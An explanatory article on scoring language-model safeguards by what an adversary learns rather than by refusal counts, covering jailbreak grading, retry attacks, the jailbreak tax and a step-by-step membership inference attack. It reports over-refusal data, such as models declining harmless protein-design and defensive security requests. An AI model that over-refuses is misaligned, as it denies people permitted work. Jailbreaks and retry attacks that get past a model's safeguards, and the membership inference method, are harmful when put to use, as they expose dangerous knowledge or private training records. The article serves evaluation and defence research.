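# Measuring What an Adversary Learns Rather Than Whether a Model Refused

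## Two ways to score a safeguard

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want to keep those models from revealing some information. A model may be able to reproduce a private person's medical record from its training data, or provide enough chemistry to help someone make a weapon. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent the model from revealing such information, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring how customers use the system. An adversary is a person or program that tries to get the information despite the safeguards.

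An evaluator can score a safeguard by whether the model refused or by what the adversary gained. Most safety scores measure only refusals, and a model can do well on them while giving an adversary everything they wanted.

### What developers usually count

Counting refusals takes little effort. The evaluator sends the model a fixed set of dangerous requests and reports the refusal rate, which is the share the model declines. A related measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attack attempts whose output a grader labels as forbidden content. The grader may be a rule, a classifier or another language model. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers generally treat safety as refusal of harmful questions, although recent work has started to give credit for safe answers that are also helpful.

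Developers report figures of this kind in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of prepared attacks that the model refused and, for difficult conversations drawn from real use, the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a chapter of harmful-request tests. It also reports a different kind of judgement, on whether the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could, and kept extra biological safeguards on the version it released to the public. A count of refusals could not have settled this question, because it concerns what a person can do with the model's help.

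Refusal rate and attack success rate do not add up to 100%. In a test that *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) describes, the model GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of direct harmful requests, while the attack success rate was 2.7%. About half the responses therefore contained neither an explicit refusal nor a successful harmful answer. A low refusal rate can mean that a model helps adversaries, or that it avoids the subject without explicitly refusing.

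### Two models that trade places

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives two models the same 100 dangerous requests, all related to one harmful project. Model A refuses 95, but the five it answers contain everything the project needs. Model B refuses only 60, but its 40 answers add nothing to what a web search would find.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 95% | 60% |
| Attack success rate, if the grader marks every answer as forbidden content | 5% | 40% |
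| What the adversary gains beyond a web search | All the project needs | Nothing |

A developer who chose between them by either percentage would release model A, the only one that makes the project possible. A more careful grader, one that didn't count answers anyone could find online, would lower model B's attack success rate to zero and rank the two models correctly. Model A's rate would still be a reassuring 5%, though, because the percentage gives every answer the same weight.

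The web search in this example is the baseline, which is what the adversary knows or can do without the model under test. Model B looks harmless only in comparison with that baseline. The same 40 answers might greatly help an adversary with no internet connection or library, so a claim about what a model reveals is incomplete unless the evaluator states what the adversary started with.

Real models show a milder form of the same reversal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in sets of three. The prompts in each set differed only in the target protein: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6, which refused most often, must have refused most of the harmless prompts too, since they made up a third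 of the total. Grok 4.20 best distinguished the harmless prompts from the riskiest ones, yet it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Nine of 18 frontier models also tended to hedge and then help with the riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no count misses. These results are good evidence that refusal rate misranks models on their ability to tell risky work from harmless work, but weaker evidence about danger, because the study scored refusals and did not measure what a reader would have learned from the answers.

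### Writing down what an adversary knows

To score a gain in knowledge, an evaluator needs to record what the adversary knows, usually as a set of probabilities. Suppose a question has four possible answers and only one is right. An adversary with no idea which is right gives each a probability of 25%. These probabilities, held before seeing the model's output, are the prior. The adversary then questions the model and raises the probability of the right answer to 50%. The updated probabilities are the posterior.

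The size of the gain is the logarithm, to base 2, of the posterior divided by the prior:

gain = log₂(posterior / prior) = log₂(0.50 / 0.25) = 1 bit

An adversary gains one bit each time their belief in the correct answer doubles, so someone who goes from 25% to 100% gains two bits. The prior includes what the adversary could learn without the model, so someone who had already reached 50% by searching the web and is still at 50% after using the model has gained zero bits.

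In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) start from this ratio to score language models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Their adversary is a language model, so they can read the probability it gives each option before and after it questions the model under test. They prefer probabilities to a count of right answers because the count can miss what the adversary learns. An adversary whose confidence in the right option rises from 30% to 90% may have picked that option both times, in which case its test score would not improve.

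They also formalise the contrast between refusals and knowledge. In the approach they criticise, each request has a set of forbidden outputs, and the adversary scores one if the model's reply is in that set and zero otherwise. In their own approach, the adversary has beliefs about a forbidden answer and tries to improve them by asking any questions that help, so the adversary can succeed even if no single reply is forbidden.

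The bit itself comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited the word to J. W. Tukey and used the unit to measure uncertainty. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Four equally likely options have an entropy of two bits. If the model's reply correctly rules out two of them, two equally likely options remain, and the adversary's uncertainty falls from two bits to one.

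Mutual information is the average of such reductions. Write X for the right answer and Y for the model's reply, and let H(X|Y) be the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the adversary has seen Y. Then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

which *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) describes as the adversary's gain from the observation. If the adversary revises beliefs correctly, mutual information also equals the average of log₂(posterior / prior) over all answers and replies.

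In a single exchange, the fall in entropy and the gain in true belief can differ widely. Suppose a model confidently names a wrong option and the adversary believes it, moving to 90% on that option and about 3.3% on each of the other three. Entropy falls from two bits to about 0.6, but belief in the right answer falls from 25% to about 3.3%, so the gain is about −2.9 bits. An evaluator worried about dangerous knowledge should track the probability of the correct answer, because a drop in entropy may only mean that the model has misled the adversary.

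### Perfect secrecy

The idea of scoring a defence by what its opponent learns is older than AI safety. Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treated codebreaking as a change in probabilities. An enemy starts with a prior over the messages that might have been sent, intercepts a ciphertext, and calculates a posterior. Shannon defined perfect secrecy as the case in which the posterior equals the prior for every message and every ciphertext. An enemy who has the whole ciphertext and knows how the cipher works, but lacks the key, then learns nothing about which message was sent.

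Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, turns the definition into a condition that a designer can check. With M for the message and E for the intercepted text,

P(M|E) = P(M) × P(E|M) / P(E)

so posterior and prior agree exactly when P(E|M) = P(E), that is, when the chance of seeing a given text does not depend on the message behind it. Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. Under one key "yes" becomes 0 and "no" becomes 1; under the other they swap. An enemy who intercepts a 0 cannot tell which message it came from. The price is key material: perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

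Weaker ciphers leak information gradually. Shannon took a short English text encrypted with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, and calculated the probability an enemy would assign to the true text after intercepting each letter. After one letter it was 2.8%, which is just that letter's frequency in English, so nothing had leaked yet. It rose to 3.8% after two letters, 11% after three and 37% after four, when a wrong reading was still more probable, and reached 100% after five.

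The definition does not mention refusals, and a language model can refuse to answer and still fail it. Suppose an adversary is trying to find the right answer among four equally likely options, and the model says "no" to each wrong option but refuses to comment on the right one. After trying all four, the adversary has three denials and one refusal. The refusal identifies the right answer, so the adversary gains two bits even though the model never stated the forbidden fact.

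Perfect secrecy is too strict for most practical purposes, and cryptographers later adopted weaker standards. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) describes one of these, Goldwasser and Micali's semantic security. They defined an adversary's advantage as the increase in its chance of guessing some function of the message after seeing the ciphertext. Semantic security requires that advantage to be negligible for any adversary with a realistic amount of computing time.

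A long-standing difficulty with this approach is that someone must supply the prior. Shannon himself asked how anyone could check whether an enemy's estimates were correct. He replied that only extreme errors matter in practical codebreaking, because the number of possible messages grows exponentially with their length and the measures are logarithmic. That reasoning does not apply to a four-option question. An evaluator who assumes a prior of 25% for an adversary who began at 50% will overstate the gain by one bit, which is the entire gain in the example above.

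### Average case and worst case

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide the event that matters. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) argues that an average suits an engineer who will use a channel many times, but an adversary may see only one output, or a few. For example, if each of Model A's 100 requests were a four-option question and it fully revealed five answers, it would leak ten bits in all, an average of a tenth of a bit per question.

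Issa and colleagues repeat a starker example from computer security, in which the secret is a random 64-bit number. One system publishes the whole secret whenever the number is divisible by eight, and otherwise publishes a fixed value. Another always publishes only the first nine bits. The first system looks slightly safer by mutual information, at about 8.2 bits compared with 9 for the second. But an adversary who watches the first system learns the entire secret one time in eight, while one who watches the second has about a one in 36 quadrillion chance of guessing it.

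Worst-case measures address cases like this, and each must specify which worst case it considers. Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage, which assumes that the designer does not know which fact about the secret the adversary wants and so considers the most damaging one. A maximal leakage of ℓ bits means that the adversary's chance of guessing any such fact correctly grows by a factor of at most 2 to the power ℓ. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, though it still averages over the outputs the adversary might see. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead takes the worst result over repeated attempts, so a model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attacks. This quickly becomes harder as n grows. A model that gave way independently in 1% of attempts would withstand 100 of them only about 37% of the time.

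### What there is to learn

An adversary may learn a fact about a training record, such as whether a particular patient's file was in the data. The evaluator can measure this reliably because they can train a model with or without the record, know the truth in each case, and set the adversary's prior themselves. If the adversary instead learns a dangerous answer, the evaluator knows which answer is correct but has to estimate what the adversary believed beforehand. The adversary may also gain the practical skill to carry out a task. Evaluators can't express that skill directly as a probability, so they measure it with uplift trials, in which some people attempt the task with the model's help and others without it.

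## What refusal rates and attack success rates count

To report that a model refused 95% of dangerous requests, an evaluator has to choose the requests, decide how many times to try each one, label the replies and combine the labels into a percentage. Measuring an attack success rate takes the same steps, but the evaluator usually alters the requests first with a jailbreak, any technique for getting a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. The choices at each step can change the result substantially even if the model stays the same.

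### The requests

Researchers often reuse requests from earlier work. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The papers reused AdvBench, a list of 520 requests from 2023, more than any other set. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in that list, so nearly 5% of a model's score depends on how it handles one topic.

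Some lists also contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that another team had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The team that wrote the list had reported success rates of 31% to 52% without a jailbreak, and above 80% in some categories, but these rates are less alarming given that the list includes such requests.

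### Keywords, classifiers and rubrics

The simplest grader searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help" and counts any reply without them as a successful attack. It therefore counts nonsense, jokes and changes of subject as dangerous answers, and it can miss a reply that apologises and then answers.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless text. It can recognise a joke, but its errors depend on the categories it was trained on. OpenAI's Moderation classifier, for example, has no category for misinformation, so it tends to pass fake news. It also classifies the reply without the request, and Wan and colleagues found that it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

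In rubric grading, the evaluator gives a general-purpose language model the request, the reply and written scoring instructions. These range from a one-line prompt for a harm score between 1 and 5 to a long list of rules. The model can take context into account, but it may be too weak in chemistry or programming to tell whether an answer would work.

Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models under attack. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found 48 real successes. Four of the graders made these errors:

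| Grader | Real successes missed (of 48) | Other replies wrongly counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 |

A rubric grader with stated criteria and a yes-or-no verdict came closest to the human labels, which put the two models almost level, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Llama-2 looked more vulnerable under HarmBench (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3) but less vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation (3.5% against 7.7%). The HarmBench gap could be chance given the number of comparisons, and a second person might have labelled some replies differently. Still, a researcher using only HarmBench and another using only OpenAI Moderation could have published opposite conclusions.

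Even with a fixed grader, the attack success rate depends on which scores count as successes. Wan and colleagues reported a rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more out of 5, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5, as some papers do.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports less favourable results for language models as graders. On 6,442 samples that humans had checked, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average, and they inflated attack success rates. One reason is that attacks can produce garbled text unlike the harmful answers the graders learned to recognise. The better agreement in Wan and colleagues' test may be partly due to easy cases. All eight graders rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies, and all their disagreements were among 112 others, which included 39 of the 48 real successes.

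### Successful attacks with useless answers

Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. The paper describing the attack showed the opening of a reply that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues read the replies from their own attempt in full, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests with a rubric grader that scores how useful each reply is:

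score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A rambling reply that doesn't refuse and gets 0.25 on both of those ratings has a final score of 0.25, while a keyword grader would give it the maximum score.

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to label 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated the human score by 0.48 on average, and the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01. Keyword matching's ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated highly tended to be ones people found less useful. The rubric's ranking had a correlation of 0.85.

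StrongREJECT still doesn't measure what an adversary gains. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which made the replies easy to check and safe to publish. A perfect score therefore shows that the safeguard failed, but the adversary may have saved only an hour of work.

Souly and colleagues suspected that so many answers were poor because the attacks themselves damaged the model's performance. They tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its refusal training, so unwillingness could not explain any drop in quality. The attacks best at getting other models to answer tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on harmless exam questions.

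### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this damage using questions with known answers, because few evaluators can tell whether weapon instructions are correct. They took models that freely answered maths and biology questions and trained or instructed them to refuse those subjects. Then they attacked the models and marked the answers.

This let them separate two quantities that an attack success rate usually mixes together. One is how often the attack gets any answer at all. The other is the accuracy of those answers, which they compared with the accuracy of the original, unrestricted model:

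jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

A tax of zero means the adversary gets answers as accurate as the original model's. Llama 3.1 70B answered about 94% of 1,000 school maths problems correctly before the researchers restricted it. Under the most damaging of eight attacks, its tax was 91%, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Other attacks caused almost no loss of accuracy, and there was no clear link between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answer was. On maths problems reworded to sound criminal, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than 99% of the time under some attacks, with accuracy down by as much as 26%.

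The results on the biology questions are harder to interpret because each question has four options. The 70B model originally scored 79%, and guessing would score 25%, so an attack that wiped out all the model's knowledge would show a tax of only about 68%.

In 2025 the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, looked like a partial defence, and Nikolić and colleagues found it was just as high for a larger Llama model. Newer models have mostly lost that protection. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 attacks on five Claude models at Anthropic, using five sets of mostly biological multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2% and got past Anthropic's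 filters at least 92% of the time. Losses were larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, and an early trial on a longer, multi-step task showed a 40% loss. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

Like a StrongREJECT score, the tax doesn't account for the adversary's baseline, so the adversary may gain nothing even when the tax is zero.

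### Trying again

An adversary whose attempt fails can usually make another. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer could still truthfully report an attack success rate of 1% for such a model.

Real requests differ in difficulty, so the average success rate on one try is not enough to predict what happens over many. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of complying with each of 100 requests on every try, and another always complies with one request and never with the other 99. Attacks on both models succeed 1% of the time on the first try. After 100 tries per request, the first model has complied with about 63 requests and the second with only one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models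 under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that some attack methods that do worse than others on one try do better over many.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect when they varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% over most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. They also gave Llama 2 7B the 160 flawed requests described above, unaltered, 50 times each. The model gave at least one successful answer to 83% of them. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60% on Llama 2 models. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different graders, but repeating the unaltered requests seems to have worked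 about as well as most of the jailbreaks.

Counting a request as a success if any try works makes sense if the adversary can tell which try worked. Someone who wants working code can run each version until one works, but someone who gets 100 conflicting answers to a factual question may have learned very little, even if one of them is right. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter count, in which a request succeeds only if every try succeeds. Under this count, an attack that works 90% of the time would score about 35% over ten tries, although it is almost certain to work at least once.

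### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates requires two conditions. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

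In one well-known study, a new jailbreak scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model. The researchers generated 392 replies to each request with the new method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but they generated only one reply with the older method. An attack that works 1% of the time on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the figures don't show which method is better.

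Two rates can also mislead when the procedure is identical, because the grader may make different errors on different models. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The rate the evaluator should expect to see is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe models, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. On model A, the grader correctly counts 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On model B, those figures are 90% and 30%. The reported success rates are therefore 46% for model A and 60% for model B, even though the true rates are equal. Using the same grader for both models doesn't prevent this gap, and neither does checking only the grader's overall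 accuracy.

Published results suggest that the choice of grader can change which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based grader. When a language model graded the same attack, the rates were 64% and 36%. They recommend that researchers report a grader's errors separately for each model and each attack, and correct for those errors where they differ.

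An accurately measured rate may still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an evaluator who defines unsafe behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply this definition without error, but the resulting rate would provide no information about safety.

### Nineteen models on identical prompts

RefusalBench, the May 2026 audit by Weidener and colleagues, avoids several of these problems. Every model received each of the matched protein-design prompts five times, with the same short instruction to act as a helpful biology assistant. Three language models graded the replies by majority vote, and no grader came from a company whose model it was grading.

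The strict refusal rate, which covers both open refusals and deflections, gives a model as much credit for refusing harmless prompts as for refusing risky ones. To correct for that, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate on the harmless prompts from the refusal rate on the riskiest ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses all of the riskiest prompts and none of the harmless ones scores 1.

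| Model | Strict refusal, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Riskiest prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

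J also has a problem, because someone must decide which prompts a model should refuse. The riskiest prompts in the matched sets still described legitimate research, and a developer could reasonably want its model to help with some of them. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of those. If the harmful prompts replace the riskiest research prompts in the calculation, the model's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, the second highest of the 19 models.

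Gemini was also among the models that often hedged before helping. It gave partial answers to the riskiest prompts 64.3% of the time, and those answers might have left out all of the important information or almost none of it.

### What refusal counts do well

Refusal rates are still useful. They are quick and cheap to measure. Souly and colleagues could run and grade a dozen attacks on all 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. The tests are also easy to repeat when a new version of a model comes out. If a company's policy is that its model will decline a certain kind of request, a refusal rate tests that policy directly, without assumptions about who is asking or what they already know. On the audit's 15 openly harmful prompts, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only about 1% of the time. That is enough to show, without an elaborate study of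 adversaries, that these models, as tested, had almost no safeguard of this kind.

Refusal rates can also reveal over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests, which leakage measures miss. A model that refuses everything leaks nothing, so it would get a perfect score on what adversaries learn. Evaluators can detect over-refusal by pairing dangerous prompts with harmless ones. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, refusals of the harmless protein prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. Refusals of the riskiest ones were already at 100%, so researchers lost help on these prompts with no visible gain in safety.

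Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, found a similar problem in computer security, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" made refusal 2.72 times as likely. Telling the model that the work was authorised also seemed to increase refusals. When the researchers removed such statements from prompts that models had refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

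### Training on the content of the answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses two versions of a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance to explain why OpenAI has moved its training away from refusals. Both versions ask for the same technical details, but one sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model refused the suspicious version and answered the other in full. The refusal rate for the pair is 50%, but an adversary who tried both wordings would have the whole answer.

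Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the model for what its reply contains. One grader gives the reply a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of OpenAI's policy. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, because h is low. A reply that withholds the dangerous details, explains why and offers a safe alternative can score well on both s and h. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to judge replies by whether they would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which is much closer to judging them by what an adversary gains.

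Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also milder. On prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so a pair that OpenAI trained almost identically provides better evidence. Outside reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the model with refusal training. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit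 behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. In this comparison, safe-completion training mainly made the model more helpful, with little or no loss of safety.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that preserves the model's refusal boundary but steers its replies towards explanations and constructive alternatives. With either this method or safe-completion training, a keyword grader could count a careful partial answer as a successful attack or treat an apology as proof that the model gave nothing away. Safe-completion training scores the content of each reply, but it scores replies separately and so cannot detect what an adversary assembles from several answers that each look harmless.

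## Membership inference and how the choice of test re-ranked privacy defences

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It is the most common way to check whether a model leaks information about the people in its data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease and lets outside researchers use it. Anyone who can tell that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has the disease, even if the model never reproduces a word of the record.

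A chatbot's refusal to say whose data it trained on offers little protection against membership inference, because the adversary doesn't need to ask. Models usually fit the records they trained on slightly better than other records, and the adversary looks for that difference in the probabilities the model assigns.

### The membership game

Researchers define the adversary's success through a game, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set out as follows:

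1. An evaluator draws records at random from a larger population and trains a model on them.
2. The evaluator tosses a coin. On heads, they pick a record from the training data. On tails, they pick a new record from the same population.
3. The adversary receives the record and can query the model. They can also draw other records from the population and train models of their own.
4. The adversary guesses whether the record was in the training data, and wins if the guess is right.

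The coin sets the adversary's prior at 50%, so the most they can gain from a correct belief is one bit.

Most attacks give each record a score and classify it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model fits the record. For a model that classifies images, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the image's recorded label. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss is some evidence of membership.

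### Why average accuracy misleads

Early studies mostly reported accuracy, the share of rounds the adversary wins. Carlini and colleagues tried the loss attack on a model they had trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The attack was 60% accurate, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, none were. The attack could confidently identify only images that were not in the training data.

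Average accuracy can also hide harm to a small group. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely exposes one person in every thousand, while the second is practically useless.

Many studies report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages over every threshold, including those at which the adversary would wrongly label most non-members as members.

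Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% of non-members, and reporting the true positive rate at that threshold, which is the share of members the attack identifies. For the loss attack on CIFAR-10, this rate was zero.

### The likelihood ratio attack

The loss attack fails partly because some records are harder to fit than others. A clear photograph of a frog may have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, while a strange one may have a high loss even if it did. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, allows for this by estimating how models behave on each record with and without training on it:

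1. The adversary trains many reference models on random samples of data, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. For each reference model, the adversary finds the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and converts it to a score, φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, and the conversion spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
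3. The adversary fits one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the scores of the models trained with the record, and another to the scores of the models trained without it. Each has a mean μ and a variance σ².
4. The adversary calculates the same score for the model under attack and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second:

Λ = N(φ | μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ | μ_out, σ²_out)

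5. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the adversary accuses the record of being a member. A higher threshold gives fewer false accusations but misses more members.

For example, suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 1 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the model under attack scores 3.5, the first curve is about 20 times as high as the second at that score. An adversary who was 50% sure beforehand that the record was in the training data should now be about 95% sure, but one who was 1% sure should now be only about 17% sure.

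A likelihood ratio test identifies the most members possible at any given false positive rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces each model's behaviour to one score and assumes the scores are Gaussian.

The attack's main drawback is the compute needed to train the reference models. An adversary can reuse them for many records, since each model trains on a random half of the data, but Carlini and colleagues still trained 256 for most of their experiments. They also describe a version that needs less compute. It uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the score is unusually high for a non-member.

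When earlier attacks were retested on CIFAR-10, ranking them by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate. One attack that made confident guesses only about unusual images had the lowest accuracy, 53.5%, but it identified 2.2% of members at that false positive rate, more than any other earlier attack measured this way. The loss attack had an accuracy of 59.4% in this comparison and again identified no members. LiRA did best on both measures, with an accuracy of 63.8% and a true positive rate of 8.4%.

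### How often an accusation is right

A false positive rate of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of accusations are correct. That depends on the base rate, the share of candidates who really are members. If the base rate is π, the share of accusations that are right, or precision, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose an attack identifies 4% of members and falsely accuses 0.1% of non-members, and an adversary uses it on 100,000 people:

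| Share who are members | Members accused | Non-members accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 400 | 90 | 82% |
| 1% | 40 | 99 | 29% |

The membership game corresponds to the first row, because the coin flip makes half the candidates members. Someone testing which of a city's residents took part in a medical study would be closer to the last row, or well below it.

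The adversary learns more from each accusation in the last row, even though most of those accusations are false. Their belief that an accused person is a member rises from 1% to 29%, a gain of about 4.8 bits, compared with just under one bit in the first row. The gain measures how much the adversary learned from the model, while precision measures how likely an accusation is to be true. A 29% probability would be poor evidence in court, but it could still be enough to prompt further investigation of that person.

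### Name and shame

The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is still an average over people, so it can hide a severe leak about one of them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, and it reveals nothing about anyone else.

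If a defence fails to protect one person in a training set of 25,000 records, that person has no privacy. But an attack that identifies only their record has a true positive rate of 0.004%, so the defence looks excellent. Adding more people to the data would lower the rate further without helping the victim. Attack success rates have the same flaw.

Aerni and colleagues tested how unevenly a real model exposes its training data, using 20,000 models that were each trained without a privacy defence on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used 64 of the models as reference models for LiRA and attacked the rest.

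The attack was first measured in the usual way. The threshold for each model was set so that LiRA wrongly labelled 0.1% of non-members as members. At that threshold, LiRA correctly identified 4% of members on average.

They then examined each image separately across all the models, setting its threshold so that LiRA would wrongly flag it as training data in only 0.1% of the models that had not trained on it. For the most exposed image, LiRA correctly detected membership in 99.9% of the models that had trained on it.

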